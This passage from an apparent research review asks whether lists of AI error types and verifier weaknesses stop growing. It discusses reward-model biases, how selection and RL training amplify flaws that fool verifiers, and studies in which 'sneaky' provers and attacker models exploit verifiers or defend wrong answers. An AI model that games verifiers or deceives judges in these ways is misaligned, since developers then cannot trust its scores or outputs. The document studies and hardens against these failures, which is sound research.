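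But the list was already frozen, and the procedure retried any defect without a label until it had one, so a defect of a new type had to end up under an existing name. The solutions also covered the same 30 problems the taxonomy came from, which makes new types less likely. A better test would run the first pass again on Nemotron's defects, without the "other" entries, and count the additions.

### From sixty categories to six

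Combining many published lists can also make a taxonomy appear to settle. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on AI agent failures, covering 19 benchmarks. They listed every error category in the papers, more than 60 in all, then merged and split groups until each corresponded to a separate stage of an agent's work. They ended with six clusters: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the measurements.

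The sixth cluster concerns faults in benchmarks, such as test questions that leaked into training data, so only five describe what agents do wrong. The clusters are also broad. Albayaydh and colleagues merged invented function names with incorrect numbers of function calls, because both concern the choice of tool. Calling a nonexistent function and calling a real one too many times are different mistakes, and a checker could easily catch the first and miss the second.

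Albayaydh and colleagues support the six clusters by pointing out that separate research teams had drawn similar distinctions. For example, one paper had sorted tool errors into seven categories and another into four, and the two sets overlap substantially, which is reasonable evidence that tool use is a natural heading. Other matches are looser. Albayaydh and colleagues match the three main categories of MAST, a list of failures in teams of agents, to the clusters on coordination and measurement validity, but one of those categories covers failures to verify work, which is not the same as a flawed benchmark.

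Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, and they call their work a narrative synthesis rather than a systematic review. Reducing 60 categories to six shows that a few headings can cover everything published so far, but not how many of the 60 are distinct error types or whether a 28th paper would add another. GRACE's second run, which returned the same eight types, has the same limitation because people had merged the clusters to a similar level of detail.

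### How to tell whether a list is still growing

Developers can check for growth without collecting new data. They fix the definitions, shuffle the errors, and count the types in the first quarter and in the whole set. They repeat this with new shuffles and average the counts. If the list is finite and the sample contains nearly all of its types, the two counts will be almost the same. On the 1/k² list, the whole set will contain about twice as many types as the quarter.

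When Lai and colleagues gave BiasScope four times as much data for one judge, the number of biases it found slightly more than doubled, which is about the rate of the 1/k² list. Böhme's fuzzer ran 14 times as long on the image library and found 9 percent more paths. Neither result concerns types of reasoning error, but together they show that the number of finds from a search of fixed material can either level off or keep growing.

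The check requires a consistent standard for deciding whether two errors have the same type. A model that reads a long codebook before each decision may group errors together more readily as the codebook grows, which would flatten the curve. Annotators can avoid this by labeling all the errors first, then counting the types with the errors in random order.

They should also count main categories and subcategories separately, because Wang and colleagues' eight main categories could be complete after a few dozen defects while new subcategories are still appearing.

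## Does the list settle when models change or learn to satisfy the verifier?

Estimates of unseen error types assume that future errors come from the same source as past ones. But developers replace their models, give them new tasks, and train them on the verifier's scores, and each of these can change which errors occur.

If no error type is more than c times as common in the new source as in the old one, the unseen types together are at most c times as common as before. With c = 3, a missing mass of 1.2 percent could grow to at most 3.6 percent. If the new source produces a type that the old one never did, no such c exists, and the estimate from the old source doesn't limit the missing mass in the new one.

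### New models and new tasks

Wang and colleagues labeled a new model's errors with a fixed list of types, which can show only how the proportions of those types change. Finding new types requires open-ended annotation, or at least a working "other" category.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares five reward models from different generations, although it covers biases rather than reasoning errors. One is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four, three from the Skywork series and one from AllenAI, were at or near the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard.

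To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write three answers per school mathematics problem: a short correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one more than twice as long. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected the bias.

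Whether the newer models have a new type of bias depends on how specific the taxonomy's entries are. A taxonomy with the entry "prefers long answers" would need another entry, but one with "length bias" would already cover the newer models' bias.

Fein and colleagues also describe two biases that they consider new to research on reward models: a preference for answers in a certain position in a list, and a preference for or against the writing style of particular language models. The old DeBERTa model already has both, so a growing list doesn't by itself show that newer models fail in new ways.

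### How a rare flaw becomes common

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a model's solutions contain a flaw that always gets the verifier's top score. An audit of 500 random solutions has a 61 percent chance of including none of them. Suppose also that a developer samples n solutions to each problem and keeps the one with the highest score. If only flawed solutions reach the top score, the developer keeps a flawed one whenever at least one of the n has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

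| Solutions sampled per problem | Share of selected solutions with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Selecting the best of n solutions can make a flaw at most n times as common, because the chance that at least one of the n has it is at most n times the chance that a single solution does. The same holds for all unseen flaws together. An old estimate of how common they are therefore remains useful if the developer chooses among four solutions, but not among thousands.

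The table also assumes that sound solutions never get the top score. If 30 percent of solutions are sound and tie with the flawed ones for the top score, and the developer breaks ties at random, the flaw's share of selected solutions stays below 0.1/30.1, or about 0.33 percent, however many solutions the developer samples. If only 0.1 percent are sound, that share approaches one-half as the developer samples more. So a rare flaw is most likely to become common among selected solutions on problems the model rarely solves, or where the verifier scores the flaw higher than sound solutions.

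Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes the model that writes the solutions:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them.
2. The training algorithm raises the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.
3. The model then produces the high-scoring flaw slightly more often, so later batches contain more examples to reinforce.
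4. This continues until the flaw no longer scores above average, usually because most solutions have it, or until something else stops the training.

One thing that can stop it is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the best possible result of training with such a penalty. The new probability of a response is proportional to

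(old probability) × e^(R/β),

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a flaw scores one point more than everything else, the formula multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). A flaw in 0.1 percent of solutions has odds of 1 to 999. With β = 0.2 its share rises to 13 percent, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 96 percent. Actual training may stop well short of this result, and it cannot reinforce a flaw that the model never produces.

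A judge that misses every instance of a rare error type may do little harm in ordinary use. Training a model against that judge makes the error types the judge accepts more frequent, so the harm can grow by orders of magnitude even though the judge has not changed.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Developers who notice such a flaw usually correct the reward. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the correction can redirect the training toward another feature that also earns a high score. They call this reward bias substitution, and they classify corrections by their effects on the model trained afterward:

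| True quality of the responses | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps to get high scores from one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in a response, and ran each version with four random seeds. From no penalty to the highest one, the results changed as follows:

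- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.
- The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent.
- Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change.

Training without a length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes. The experiment does not fully establish why. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the changes to the length penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models scoring confident answers higher. But shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model ignored confidence. Repeating the training with such a reward model would help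 separate the two explanations.

Another of their findings suggests that a length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy, so a correlation between two features makes substitution possible but does not guarantee it.

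Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction worked. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, test data and true quality scores, but a different starting language model in each. Every test on the fixed data gives the same result in all four cases, but training produces a success in one, a success with a side effect in another, a substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth.

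Tests of an existing correction for length bias show that the problem also matters in practice. The method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But a developer who picks the best of several responses compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before it.

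According to a second theorem, developers can distinguish the outcomes by comparing models trained with the original and the corrected reward, provided they measure the true quality of the responses and every unwanted feature that might have changed. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had all this evidence. Twelve had reports of better quality after optimization but no measurements of the unwanted features, and five lowered quality in at least one setting.

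Even a complete test of this kind covers only the features on its list, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that pressure could still shift to a feature nobody measured. Because the test relies on the kind of list that may be incomplete, it can confirm a suspected substitution but cannot rule out an unknown one.

### Which biases can be removed?

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from inside the reward model. For the uncertainty bias, for example, they compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure". The average difference gives a direction in activation space. They then subtracted the part of each new activation that lies along this direction before the model computed its score.

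The correction worked best for biases tied to simple features:

| Bias | Before the correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Present in all five models, in either direction | Narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers |
| Uncertainty | Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percent on average | Reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models |
| Position | Moving an answer changed results by 2 to 28 percent | Reduced the variation in three models |
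| Sycophancy | Models preferred a user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases | Could not reduce harmful agreement without another cost |

The sycophancy test included only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The correction failed because agreement with a user who is right and agreement with one who is wrong lie along much the same direction, so removing it also removed useful agreement. Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to writing style in the same resistant group. Its correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of a reward model and a language model.

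Removing a bias can make a reward model worse, even when the bias is removable. In another test, the reward models chose among answers labeled with low, medium or high confidence. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another Skywork model, the same correction at full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because that model's preference had contained useful information.

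With all corrections combined, general accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. That test uses fixed responses, so by Lamparth and colleagues' argument it cannot exclude substitution. Fein and colleagues therefore also used the length correction to select the best of 64 responses. Responses improved for four of the five reward models on AlpacaEval, and average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, which would be a harder test. The two papers share several authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

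### Repeated rounds of training

If repairs accumulate, each new way of fooling a verifier should be harder to find than the last. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI with school mathematics. In each round they trained a small verifier to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

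Both models restarted from their original state in every round, but the verifier's training data included solutions by all earlier provers. Once a weakness in the verifier was fixed, it was therefore likely to stay fixed.

Over five rounds, separately trained attackers generally needed more training steps to fool the verifier. When the verifier was one-hundredth the size of the prover, measured by training compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a verifier one-thousandth the size, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until the last round.

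This trend depended on the setup. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a similar prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Under a different reward for the prover, the number of steps fell between rounds before rising again. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

The flaws also became subtler. GPT-4 still found at least one bad passage in a typical sneaky solution, but rated the rest as increasingly sound. People given 45 seconds per solution found flaws from later rounds harder to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design problems. Later rounds may therefore yield more informative examples for a taxonomy, but annotators will need more time to identify the error.

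The game did not cover flawed arguments that reached the right answer. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so the verifier learned to accept these arguments.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated the experiment with small open-weight models. They stopped their version of the original game at round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one. They also tried a variant in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution. The sneaky rewriter needed more steps in the second round than in the first. They ran eight rounds of this variant but published training curves for only the first two.

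In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total, which is 168. Before training, the sneaky rewriter counted yesterday's books twice and wrote that the verifier would accept this. After eight rounds, it correctly calculated today's 126 books but didn't add yesterday's. The original solver had made the same mistake before any training. In this case, training led the rewriter to a natural error of omission rather than a new type of error.

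Retraining also helps ordinary reward models, but only up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between training a small language model on a reward model's scores and retraining the reward model on the new outputs. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. Over four rounds, the language model became less prone to raising its score without improving, especially when Wolf and colleagues kept the data from all earlier rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap between score and quality remained with every method. Four rounds are too few to tell whether that gap would close.

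### Do repairs accumulate, or does the failure move?

One view is that a few mechanisms produce most of the ways to fool a verifier. If so, a repair should also block variants that weren't used to design it, and new models should mostly fool the verifier in ways already known. The opposing view is that the ways to fool a verifier are open-ended. In that case, an attacker who studies the repaired verifier should keep finding other ways to fool it, and repairs should sometimes make other failures more common.

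The longest series of repairs so far was to verifiers that are programs rather than LLM judges. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model look for exploits, or ways to pass the verifier without doing the task. A second model repaired the verifier after each successful exploit. Each repair took effect only after a legitimate solution had passed.

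On KernelBench, where models write programs for graphics processors, the repairs reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62 percent to zero. On Terminal Bench, a varied collection of command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. All the KernelBench tasks use the same checking code, so a repair made for one task protects them all. The final verifier for one task contained code from repairs made on 13 others. The tests on Terminal Bench vary from task to task, and fewer repairs work on other tasks. Both results are compatible with the first position if the number of mechanisms depends on how much the tasks have in common. Zhong and colleagues also write that new classes of exploits appear with every model generation, but they give no counts.

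A later version of the method allowed more rounds and used stronger attackers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) isolated the verifier from the agent's workspace before round 0. They then used a fixed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to find and repair weaknesses in 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Afterward, they had the stronger Claude Opus 5 attack the resulting tasks, with and without access to the verifier's code.

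| Repair rounds | Attacks that succeeded without the code | Attacks that succeeded with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% |

When Luna had access to the code, the success rate fell by almost ten points per round at first but by less than one point per round over the last five. Opus 5 still succeeded in 63 percent of attempts, so the slowdown doesn't mean that few exploits remained. Luna was probably failing to find exploits that Opus could. When Zeng and colleagues denied Luna access to the code during the repairs, Opus succeeded in 91 percent of its informed attacks.

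A low success rate can therefore reflect how little the attacker knows about the verifier. On KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues' repairs reduced the success rate to 2 percent or less for all three attacking models when they could not see the verifier's code. When they could see it, the same models succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts. A model in reinforcement learning falls between these two conditions, because it normally cannot read the verifier but gets feedback on a huge number of attempts.

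The same caution applies to LLM judges. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to a science question and fooled the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 12 of 198 runs, or in 18 when it had more strategic instructions. According to the paper, these rates cover only two fixed strategies, and an adaptive opponent might succeed more often.

One Terminal Bench task fits both positions. Each repair led the attacking model to a different exploit, which fits the second position. But the series ended, and Opus 5 then failed in all three attempts on the final version, after succeeding in all three on a version with a single repair. Three failures are weak evidence that no exploit remains, because an attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.

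A falling success rate alone doesn't show which position is right, because repairs that remove the easiest failures first would lower the rate even if the list were endless. The mechanisms behind the successes would be more informative. If later successes repeat a few mechanisms, repairs are likely to accumulate, while a steady supply of new mechanisms would favor the second position. These studies of repeated rounds report training steps, scores or success rates, but none tracks how many new mechanisms appeared in each round.
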